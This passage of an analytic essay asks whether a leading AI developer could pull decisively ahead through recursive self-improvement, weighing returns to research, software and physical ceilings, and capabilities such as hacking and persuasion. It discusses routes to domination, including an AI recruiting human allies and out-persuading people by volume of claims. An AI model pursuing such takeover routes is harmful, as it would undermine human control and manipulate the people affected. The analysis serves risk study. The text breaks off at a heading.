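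The two results support opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption holds the number of large experiments constant and could badly distort the second estimate. It also puts training computing power on both sides of the second regression, so the very close fit is weak evidence for the model.

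Forethought's earlier paper suggests several ways around the bottleneck. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, stop experiments once the answer is clear, and learn from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, better algorithms improve the largest training runs and the experiments equally, so the number of full-scale experiments doesn't rise. Learning from smaller models multiplies that number by a fixed factor, which speeds up progress but does not remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

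### What past progress consisted of

Estimates of *r* also assume that research effort produced past efficiency gains. A newsletter article from Epoch AI gives reasons to doubt this. Its author guesses that the computing power needed to reach a given capability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Some estimates of *r* use an older figure of threefold. Tenfold is 3.3 doublings and threefold is 1.6, so using the newer figure would by itself roughly double *r*.

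But new algorithms don't easily explain the faster figure, a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, efficiency would have grown a millionfold in the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and their designs don't look different enough to account for that. The author thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text that other models generated, and much of the rest from a few inventions whose benefits grow with computing power.

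The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the main example of an improvement that helps more as computing power grows. In one set of experiments it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor above 20,000, but that number is very uncertain because the experiments stopped at about 10^18. Researchers invented the transformer once, and its advantage then kept growing as training runs got larger. A calculation that credits the whole gain to research effort overestimates *r*, because the advantage would stop growing on fixed hardware.

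Forethought's reduction from 3 to 1.7 for fixed hardware scale accounts for some of this effect, but perhaps not all of it. The objection is weaker if most of the progress came from better data, because better data could still improve models without more chips. Epoch's author came to think a software intelligence explosion is less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

### Evidence from chips and chess

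Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on undersupported assumptions about growth. His evidence includes the history of computer chips. *Summary*, an online digest of his argument, reports, based on Bloom and colleagues (2020), that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept doubling hardware capacity about every two years only by spending far more on research.

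That is severe fishing-out, but it doesn't imply an *r* below 1. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings, so *r* was about 5. Forethought estimates *r* at about 7 for computing hardware generally and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, but warns that these figures may be too high. Falling research productivity therefore shows that β is positive, but is weak evidence about whether the feedback from better AI could outweigh it. Chips may also be unusual, since Forethought notes that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software.

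The computer scientist Ed Felten made a more direct case for weak returns in a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in January 2018. For more than 30 years, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had grown exponentially, but the playing strength of the best chess programs had risen in a straight line. If designing better machines works the same way, intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. It then grows roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line. In the growth equation, that corresponds to an *r* of 0.5 or less, and the ratio between the leader's capability and its followers' would approach 1 even without a ceiling.

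Readers objected that the straight line depends on the unit. In chess, a player's expected score depends on the difference in ratings, and a player rated 100 points higher is expected to win 64% of the points in a match. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) concedes that exponentiating the ratings turns linear growth into exponential growth without changing any prediction about who wins. Felten still preferred the ordinary rating because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI. That is a sensible reason to use it in chess, but self-improvement depends on how much research a machine does, which no rating system measures.

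His model also leaves out the extra AI researchers that more efficient software lets a developer run. The logarithmic case therefore holds only if extra copies also add very little. This is true in one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, where millions of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only logarithmically more than one would, because the easy discoveries are gone. Felten thought similar returns in machine design were very plausible, though he said nobody can know for sure.

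### Why Yudkowsky expected strong returns

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection works through small, undirected changes, but the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* was not followed by one ten times as long from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a population. If each improvement to the brain had brought much smaller benefits than the last, most would have disappeared and evolution would have nearly stopped. Given the same returns, an AI that redesigns itself would improve faster and faster, because each gain would make it a better designer.

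He also uses the catch-up argument in reverse to infer that returns to intelligence did not diminish sharply. If they had, other species should have nearly caught up with humans while humans made the later, harder improvements, yet only humans have full language and technology. By contrast, many species are poisonous, and none dominates the others through far better poison.

The inference is weaker than it looks because chimpanzees were not trying to follow humans, and selection probably favoured intelligence much more strongly in human ancestors, as Yudkowsky accepts. Neanderthals were closer competitors who lived alongside modern humans and then died out, so the present gap partly reflects who survived. The fossil evidence is also indirect, because Yudkowsky relies largely on brain size but thinks that most of the difference between humans and their ancestors lies in how the brain works.

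His second reason is that human researchers leave much room for improvement. They sleep, spend years in school, repeat one another's work, and communicate through slow speech. This supports a large initial gain from automation but gives less support to a high *r*, because a developer can remove these inefficiencies only once.

### What the evidence from 2026 adds

According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude models wrote 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its programming tool Claude Code, and that code output per person had risen eightfold. These are the company's own figures, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. Even if research labour had grown eightfold, a p of 0.3 would make software progress only 8^0.3, or about 1.9, times as fast, so a developer could automate most of its coding without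 a dramatic change in its pace.

The systems can also handle longer tasks now. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) lists task lengths, in human working time, of about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours by May 2026. He points out that much of an AI researcher's work breaks into tasks that take a few hours. This is good evidence that full automation is getting closer, but it doesn't measure *r*, because computing power and human effort were growing at the same time.

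*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. It describes AI development as a network of feedback loops, in which a loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose 10% better AI makes research 5% more productive, and 10% more productive research makes AI 6% better. The loop's strength is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is below 1, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. In a rough calculation with existing data, the paper finds that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger.

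This doesn't contradict a median *r* of 1.2. Forethought's figure describes a developer whose AI does all the research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues measured loops that still depend on human researchers. As automation advances, better AI contributes more to research, even if fishing-out stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, since AI may get better at benchmarks for AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. A leader could then pull ahead in research but gain much less elsewhere.

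*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond the software loop by adding feedback between research sectors and from higher economic output to research funding. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce explosive growth within six years. The leader therefore might not slow down even if the software *r* is below 1, but the outcome would then depend on chips and money, which take longer to build up than software.

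The delay between an improvement and its use in research also affects how fast a leader advances. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay explicitly, along with the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of further progress. In Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons appeared late. With the same multiplication but no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Long training runs and experiments similarly slow an AI leader even when *r* is above 1, which gives followers more time to copy it.

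### Copying and rediscovering

A follower that has to find every improvement for itself must do as much research as the leader did. Copying lets it skip some of that work, but fishing-out makes the amount it skips depend heavily on how recent the copied work is. By the definition of *r*, software grows as cumulative effort to the power *r*. The latest doubling of software therefore accounts for 44% of all the effort ever spent if *r* is 1.2, and 69% if *r* is 0.6, so a follower that can copy everything except that doubling still has to do about half of the total work or more. A leader gains more from protecting its newest discoveries when fishing-out is more severe.

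How easily a follower can copy an improvement also depends on its kind. An idea for an algorithm may fit in a paper or in the memory of an employee who changes jobs. Improvements in data can spread through a model's answers, because a developer can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. Epoch's article cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training computing power. The article suggests such imitation may help explain how DeepSeek approached OpenAI's o1 within months. Imitation works only if the follower has access to the answers, so a leader can prevent it by keeping its best system for internal research. An invention like the transformer also gives a smaller gain to a follower with fewer chips, even if that follower has the full design.

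Yudkowsky adds that AI systems may be too different to exchange improvements directly, so relearning from data could be easier than borrowing code. However, a leader may earn more by selling a discovery to many developers than by keeping it.

Fast copying can make up for a high *r*. In the column for *r* = 1.2 above, a follower six months behind has 1/3,300 of the leader's software in year 4. If it could instead copy each improvement one month after the leader made it, it would have a fifth of the leader's software.

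## Estimating how high the ceiling is

A self-improving developer could stop advancing because its software can't become any more efficient, because physics limits what its chips can do, or because the task leaves nothing more to gain. Software and hardware limits cap effective compute, while a task limit caps capability no matter how much effective compute the developer has. Researchers estimate software limits mainly by comparing AI with the human brain, hardware limits from thermodynamics and the energy supply, and task limits from the task's rules and randomness.

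### How far software could improve

Forethought measures the distance to the software ceiling from the point at which AI can do all of a developer's research. It first estimates how much less efficient that AI's training is than human learning, and then how much less efficient human learning is than the best possible learning.

Forethought assumes that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. A person who becomes an expert over thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, therefore uses about 10^24 operations. Forethought supposes that a developer trains its first fully automated researcher with 10^28. If an operation in the AI is as useful as one in the brain, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient as the AI's training, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Both totals are uncertain. If the brain does ten times as many operations, for example, the gap shrinks to three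 orders of magnitude. Forethought therefore uses a range of two to six.

For the distance beyond human learning, Forethought multiplies seven possible gains:

| Possible gain over human learning | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for a brain of that size | 10–100,000× | Calculation, if brains scale like language models |
| Studying only relevant material | 3–10× | Rough count of hours |
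| Better teaching material | 3–300× | Guess |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3–100× | Guess |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10× | Rough extrapolation from IQ |
| Better learning rules | 3–30× | Guess |
| Better coordination | 3–10× | Guess |

The count of hours rests on the assumption that people spend at most eight hours a day on focused study, while an AI could use all 24. The IQ figure rests on the assumption that each doubling of the computation in a human lifetime adds about 30 points, so a tenfold increase adds about 100. For the guesses, Forethought gives reasons to expect a gain but no way to calculate its size. For example, brain signals travel slowly, and a synapse can adjust only to what happens near it, whereas a training algorithm can update a whole network at once. Evolution also searches blindly and gets stuck with poor designs. AI systems could coordinate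 by sharing their internal activations directly, while people have to use language.

Multiplying the low estimates gives a gain of about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high estimates gives 14. Forethought lowers the top figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the AI and human learning gives 6 to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

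### The undertrained brain

The largest factor in the table relies on DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which found that a language model makes the best use of its training compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, which Forethought treats as parameters, but at one data point a second it takes in only 10^9 in 30 years, or one for every 100,000 synapses. If brains followed the Chinchilla law, a much smaller model trained on much more data could match a brain with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

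Taken literally, this calculation implies that about 3 × 10^19 operations would be enough to match a human brain. The follower in the MIT comparison could buy more than that for $1,000 at the start. Models trained with that many operations fall far short of human ability, so brains can't follow the law in this simple form.

The result also depends on what counts as a data point. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell counts about 100,000 bits per glance. By that count, a lifetime supplies about 10^15 bits, roughly as many as the brain's synapses can store. Forethought accepts that the brain may scale quite differently from a language model, so its range starts at only tenfold.

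### Objections to the software estimate

When Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimate, posted it online, a reader asked why better teaching material should be worth at most 300 times and not 3,000 or three million. Known physics hardly constrains the answer, and the reader found no evidence in the paper about where the limit lies. The reader also worried that the equations and simulations around the number would make it look better supported than it was.

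Davidson conceded much of this. He had interviewed people about how AI could improve on the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. The figure for better learning rules was the least grounded because it covered every improvement not listed separately. He agreed that one could fairly argue for a much wider range and added warnings to the paper.

But he disagreed that the estimate contains no evidence. Others can check the numbers behind the gap between AI training and human learning. Ten orders of magnitude would also be an enormous gain for machine learning. The largest gain that Epoch AI has documented with confidence is about two orders of magnitude, in the cost of reaching GPT-2's level.

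A second reader objected to this comparison because Epoch measured how much less compute it took to reach a fixed level of ability, whereas Forethought's ceiling concerns how much more able a model can become with a fixed amount of compute. The room for reducing compute is clearly smaller. Sixteen orders of magnitude below 10^28 operations is 10^12, which a phone can do in about a second, and nobody expects that to be enough to train an expert researcher. Davidson accepted the point and said it weakened his case against a higher limit. The same reader noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors started out far worse than what evolution had already produced, so they had more room to improve.

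He also reran his simulation after raising the top of the range beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year barely changed, but the chance of fitting in more than ten years rose by roughly 10 percentage points, from about 15%. So the height of the ceiling matters most in the scenarios where a leader pulls furthest ahead.

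The lower end of the estimate has better support than the upper end. Human brains exist, so if Forethought is roughly right about how much they compute, software can become at least as efficient as they are. No similar example exists for the upper end, which is mostly guesswork. The catch-up argument depends on the upper end, because it works only if the ceiling is close.

### What the software range implies

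How much an order of magnitude of software progress is worth depends on the measure. If the MIT loss formula held that far, six orders would remove about 88% of a model's excess loss and 16 would remove 99.7%, so the two ceilings differ little in nats, but they could differ greatly in research ability. Forethought quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain, the lowest ceiling in the range, might give a developer 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. The gap in ability between each of them and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one.

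A lower ceiling also means a lower *r*, and therefore a weaker software explosion. Forethought's last adjustment, from 1.7 to 1.2, assumes that the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, that *r* falls evenly to zero on the way there, and that three of the ten orders will have been covered by 2030. If the ceiling were only six orders away, the same calculation would give an *r* of about 0.85, and progress would slow from the start. If it were 16 orders away, *r* would be about 1.4.

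### What physics allows chips to do

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Before the erasure, a memory cell may be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one known state. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let that uncertainty simply vanish, so it has to leave the cell as heat. Erasing one bit releases at least

E = kT ln 2

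where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, or 0.02 electronvolts, so a joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) turns this into a limit for AI chips. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one takes in 16 bits and returns eight, so it erases at least eight. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. A chip could then do at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in 2025 did about 10^13, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that current kinds of chips could improve about 200-fold, or a little over two orders, so the remaining four would require a different technology.

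Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it could use less energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on reversible computers, says that reversibility sometimes adds overheads, and that designers would have to find the point where the energy savings outweigh them. He estimates that reversible computing had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, while conventional computing had received trillions. Because so little has been spent on it, the lack of a practical reversible computer is weak evidence that nobody can build one.

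The hardware limit depends on how many chips developers can build as well as how efficient those chips are. Forethought estimates the possible increase in the number of chips from the available energy. In 2025 AI chips used about 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these would increase the energy available for AI chips by a factor of 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the energy that the sun emits would add another factor of a billion.

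| Source of further effective compute | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| Chip production with all the sun's energy | 9 | 32 |

These figures come from Forethought's work on the three feedback loops. Its summary gives about 13 orders of magnitude for software, while the body of the paper gives 12, both close to the middle of the 6-to-16 range. The figure of 12 starts from a training run of 10^29 operations instead of 10^28, which adds one order of magnitude to the gap with human learning.

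Forethought also expresses the limits in steps the size of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has so far, software has room for about four more steps, chip technology for two, and chip production for two to five.

The hardware figures are better grounded than the software figure, since physicists know how much energy it takes to erase a bit and how much the sun emits. But they are much less relevant to the first years of a leader's advance, because new chip factories take years to build. They are also upper bounds, and Forethought warns that falling returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches them.

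### Whether the brain is already near the limit

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the limits of energy efficiency, which would let computers keep improving for a long time after they match the brain. Cannell argues that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of those limits. If so, a computer as efficient as the brain would have little room left to improve, which limits the potential for an intelligence explosion.

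*Brain Efficiency* reaches its conclusion by adding costs to Landauer's minimum:

- **Reliability:** At 0.02 electronvolts per bit, thermal noise flips a switch almost half the time. At 0.1 the error rate is about 1%, and reliable switching takes about 1 electronvolt, 50 times the minimum.
- **Wiring:** In both brains and chips, most of the volume is wiring. If a signal loses energy in every nanometre of wire, the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt.
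- **Analog synapses:** A synapse multiplies signals by letting charged particles through, and the result is precise only if there are many of them. Precision equal to 8 bits takes about 100,000 particles. All the brain's synapses together then need another 0.1 to 1 watt.

The brain runs on about 10 watts, so these energy requirements put it within about a factor of ten of the minimum. Cannell also explains that the brain is so slow because an equivalent machine running at a computer's clock speed would need about 10 megawatts, and its surface would be hotter than the sun's.

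*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes all three additions. Representing a bit reliably takes more energy, but a machine could recover most of it when erasing the bit, so only the original 0.02 electronvolts has to become heat. The laws of physics also don't require multiplication to be analog. The minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and the energy that set it moving can be recovered when it slows down.

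Putting the figures in one unit shows where the disagreement lies. The brain's figure below assumes 10 watts and 10^15 operations a second.

| | Electronvolts per operation |
|---|---|
| Landauer's limit with ten erasures | 0.2 |
| Cannell's minimum for an analog multiplication | 6,000 |
| The brain | 60,000 |
| An AI chip in 2025 | 600,000 |

The brain's energy use is 300,000 times Landauer's limit, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure of six orders of magnitude, but only ten times Cannell's minimum. Nearly all the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Cannell therefore comes from the 30,000-fold difference between the two minimums.

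Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional computers, which dissipate the energy of every bit they erase, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. He also objected that his critic had not shown how to build a digital multiplier, including its wiring, that runs near the theoretical minimum. For conventional computers, his figures fit the other estimates well. His minimum, like Epoch's estimate, leaves today's chips room to improve by about two orders of magnitude. Conventional chips may well be within a factor of a few hundred of their limit, while physics allows an improvement by a factor of a few million.

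Two physicists whom Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, interviewed for its research on the brain's computing power also thought the brain was far from the fundamental limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points to the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit along its fibre. These are expert judgments, not calculations, and they concern physics in general rather than the conventional machines Cannell had in mind.

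A prize contest later collected more than 100 technical comments on his argument. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser gave prizes to four people for contributing new and substantial technical arguments. The prizes therefore don't show who was right about the limit.

Even if Cannell is right about hardware, a self-improving AI could still make large gains in software. One critic noted that rewriting a program doesn't change the thermodynamic efficiency of the chip that runs it, so a limit on the chip doesn't show that the program is already good. Cannell separately argues that the brain also learns about as efficiently as possible. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, needed about 40,000 games to match human champions at Go, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years. But AlphaZero evaluated many more possible future positions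 per move than a person does, so Cannell thinks the brain still learns more from each position.

He calls this software case softer than his hardware case, and it covers only some of what a brain does. *Brain Efficiency* concedes that the brain is probably very inefficient at tasks evolution never selected for, such as multiplying large numbers. It also sets aside the methods people learn and invent, including those for designing AI. A leader would be improving those methods, so the visual system's efficiency is weak evidence of how much better an AI researcher could become.

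### When the task leaves nothing to gain

Some outcomes are impossible to predict from the available information, however much computing power a predictor has. This irreducible uncertainty explains why the loss formula for language models levels off at about 1.7 nats. If a letter begins "I am writing to you from", the next word depends on where the writer was, which the preceding text may not reveal. At a loss of 1.7 nats, even a perfect predictor would typically give the right token a probability of only e^(−1.7), or about 18%. The 1.7 figure is an estimate of the floor, made by fitting a curve to existing models.

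In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that an error in measuring the atmosphere doubles every two days. A forecast then remains useful for

2 × log2(largest acceptable error ÷ initial error) days.

Measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times as precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days. Once measurement is the main source of error, a leader with the same instruments as the follower could forecast no further ahead, even with a million times the effective compute. The catch-up argument requires this kind of ceiling, one that is the same for everyone and that money and research can't raise.

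Games can have a ceiling too. Every chess position has a best result that a player can force, though for most positions nobody knows what it is. A player who always achieved that result could do no better against a perfect opponent, but could do better against an imperfect one, for instance by choosing the equally sound move most likely to cause a mistake. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random guarantees an even score on average against anyone, and no strategy guarantees more. Yet a player who notices that an opponent often repeats a winning choice can beat that opponent regularly. So the ceiling set by perfect play doesn't limit what a leader could gain from rivals who play imperfectly.

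### Imitating people and reaching goals

The floor of 1.7 nats limits how well a model can predict what people write, but not how well it can achieve something. Much of the irreducible loss comes from choices that make no difference to the result, so a model may design a better bridge than an engineer even if it can't predict whether the engineer's report will say "large" or "big".

Some text also takes more ability to predict than to write. For example, a page might give the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them. To predict the primes, a model has to factor the product, which is far harder. Predicting such text perfectly would therefore require abilities that its writers don't have.

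Training can also reward results directly. A chess program trained to win doesn't have to predict which move a person would make, and it may predict badly because strong players choose differently. Those errors don't show who would win. The same applies to an AI that does research and is rewarded in training for making a model faster, since testing the model can show whether it succeeded.

Prediction matters even less when a system can act more than once. Many people can keep a broom upright on their palm without knowing which way it would fall, because they only need to predict as far as the next correction. Someone trying to steer an economy or win a war would face irreducible uncertainty about the distant future, but could similarly keep adjusting as events unfolded. A leader that observed and reacted faster than its rivals could therefore keep an advantage even where it could forecast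 no better than they could.

### Mistakes about limits

People can easily mistake the limit of one method for the limit of a capability. A model that only imitates text can approach the floor in the loss formula while a model trained on results keeps improving. Chips that dissipate the energy of every bit may have two orders of magnitude of improvement left, though physics allows about six. A limit belongs to the method if a new training method or a new kind of chip would let progress continue, and it is a real ceiling if progress would require changing the laws of physics or the rules of the game.

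Mistaking the limit of one method for a capability ceiling can make the catch-up argument look stronger than it is. When a method runs out, the leader slows and followers gain on it, as they would at a ceiling. But the leader may have the most AI researchers looking for the next method, and if it finds one and keeps it secret, the gap widens again.

A limit on efficiency is also different from a limit on total power. During the dispute over the brain, one critic told Cannell that developers could make more chips. Cannell replied that this takes time and money, and that Nvidia could not quickly multiply its output even tenfold. That is a good objection to a takeover within days, but it doesn't show that there is a ceiling. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 100 million brains. *Brain Efficiency* calculates that once computers matched the brain's energy efficiency, the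 world's power supply in the near future could run up to a trillion AI agents, each the size of a human brain. Even hardware at the limit of efficiency would therefore allow an AI workforce more than 100 times the human population.

Even if two developers both had the best possible software and chips, one with ten times as much electricity as the other would have ten times as much effective compute, and the follower couldn't close that gap with better research.

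## Placing decisive capabilities below the ceiling

A distant ceiling gives a leader room to pull ahead, but this matters only if some decisive capability lies below the ceiling. A developer might be able to disable its rivals' computer networks long before its software stops improving. Or the abilities that win conflicts might flatten out near human level, so that another millionfold gain in effective compute would help its owner very little. The routes to domination that people usually name (hacking, persuasion, strategic forecasting, weapons research and industrial output) have very different limits.

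### Absolute and relative thresholds

The ability to destroy all of a rival's weapons in a surprise attack would have an absolute threshold, because a rival one month away from the same ability would be as helpless as one ten years away.

The Spanish conquests in sixteenth-century America illustrate a relative threshold. In the discussion beneath KatjaGrace's guide, a reader pointed out that a few hundred men with superior technology twice conquered a large empire. The same weapons gave Spain no such advantage over its European neighbours, who had them too. Others objected that the Spaniards also took rulers hostage, carried diseases their opponents had no immunity to, and gained many local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit human allies as well. A leader with such allies may need a smaller technological margin than one that had to win alone.

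A ceiling affects the two kinds of threshold differently. The table again uses the invented curve, with its ceiling of 100 points and six-month lag, and covers thresholds of each kind that are out of reach, barely within reach, and well within reach.

| Position | Absolute threshold | Relative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | 120 points: nobody gets there | 30-point margin: the leader never has it |
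| Barely within reach | 99 points: leader in month 43, follower in month 49 | 26-point margin: the leader has it for 4 months |
| Well within reach | 20 points: leader in month 10, follower in month 16 | 5-point margin: the leader has it for 33 months |

The ceiling protects followers from an absolute threshold only if the ceiling is too low for any developer to reach that threshold. When the threshold is just below the ceiling, small differences between developers can determine who reaches it. If worse chips limited the follower to 98 points, it would never reach a threshold of 99, and only the leader would have the capability.

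Under a shared ceiling, a relative advantage lasts as long as the leader stays ahead by the margin it needs. The argument that followers could catch up is therefore weakest where a small margin is enough.

### Cyber operations

Hacking may be one such case. A program contains a finite number of exploitable flaws, and defenders can look for them too. Once the program's owners have repaired them all, an attacker has to find another way in, such as deceiving its users.

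But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, the leader's AI finds all of them, and the follower's AI finds and repairs 50. A year later the follower has repaired 95. It has closed 90% of the gap, yet the leader still has five flaws to exploit. A flaw also remains until somebody installs the repair, which can be slow on machines that run a hospital or a power station.

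Most available measurements are of skill at attacking. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into and move through. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own risk framework. Both assessments compare a model with a fixed standard. They can show that AI has become dangerous to networks as they are now, but not how far the leader's AI could get against defenders who use a follower's AI. Measuring that would require contests in which one developer's model attacks while another's searches for flaws and repairs them.

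### Whether people are already near the ceiling

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think some important abilities have little room for improvement above human level. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

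In a podcast by EFF, a digital-rights group, Narayanan gives two reasons why faster thinking often doesn't help. Sometimes people lack knowledge that they can get only by studying the world. Doctors would not be much better if they could compute faster, because researchers have learned only so much about the body and drugs. In other tasks, people already perform as well as possible. He doubts, for example, that any text could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe.

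If this is right, the skill at forecasting or persuasion needed for domination may lie above the ceiling, and a follower would be nearly level with the leader as soon as it matched a good human professional. *AI is not normal technology* replies that the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already failing or soon will. Results from 2026 allow a better test of both.

### Persuasion

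In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

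The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some groups had a lot of help. The 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. Most returned for a second study after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

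| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two studies was higher than the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence relative to the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for conversations with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

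So human experts are not at the ceiling for persuasion by text. Narayanan and Kapoor's stricter prediction is still open, because agreeing with a policy or giving away part of a small bonus falls far short of acting against one's own interests.

How the AI won also suggests that its lead may not grow much further. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the number of claims closely predicted the change in opinion across all groups of persuaders. The claims' accuracy seemed to matter little. The AI therefore appears to have won by saying more, rather than by finding arguments that people had missed.

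Readers' time and attention limit how far a leader can extend that advantage. Six of the AI's messages contain about 1,800 words, which take most people seven or eight minutes to read. Tripling the number of claims again would take more than 5,000 words unless the AI put more claims in each sentence. A leader with a thousand times the follower's effective compute could hold many more conversations, but it would still have to reach people and keep their attention, whereas the participants in these experiments were paid to take part.

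Most of the AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. By then, the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A leader that relied on persuasion would have to act quickly or keep talking to the same people.

Evidence from elections points the same way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic (Yet)* argues that generative AI influenced the 2024 elections much less than many people predicted, partly because campaigns struggle to reach their intended audiences and targeted messages add little. Those elections came before the strongest models in the experiments, but better arguments don't remove either obstacle.

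Persuasion is a relative advantage wherever somebody argues the other side. Nobody did in these experiments, which also compared AI with people rather than the leader's AI with a follower's. If two developers both had AI that beats world champions, neither might be able to out-argue the other. Even then, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could influence public contests by choosing which positions their models argue for. That power comes from having many users and doesn't require the best model. The threshold could be absolute in a narrower case where a single success is enough, such as persuading one official to hand over control of something irreplaceable.

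### Strategic forecasting

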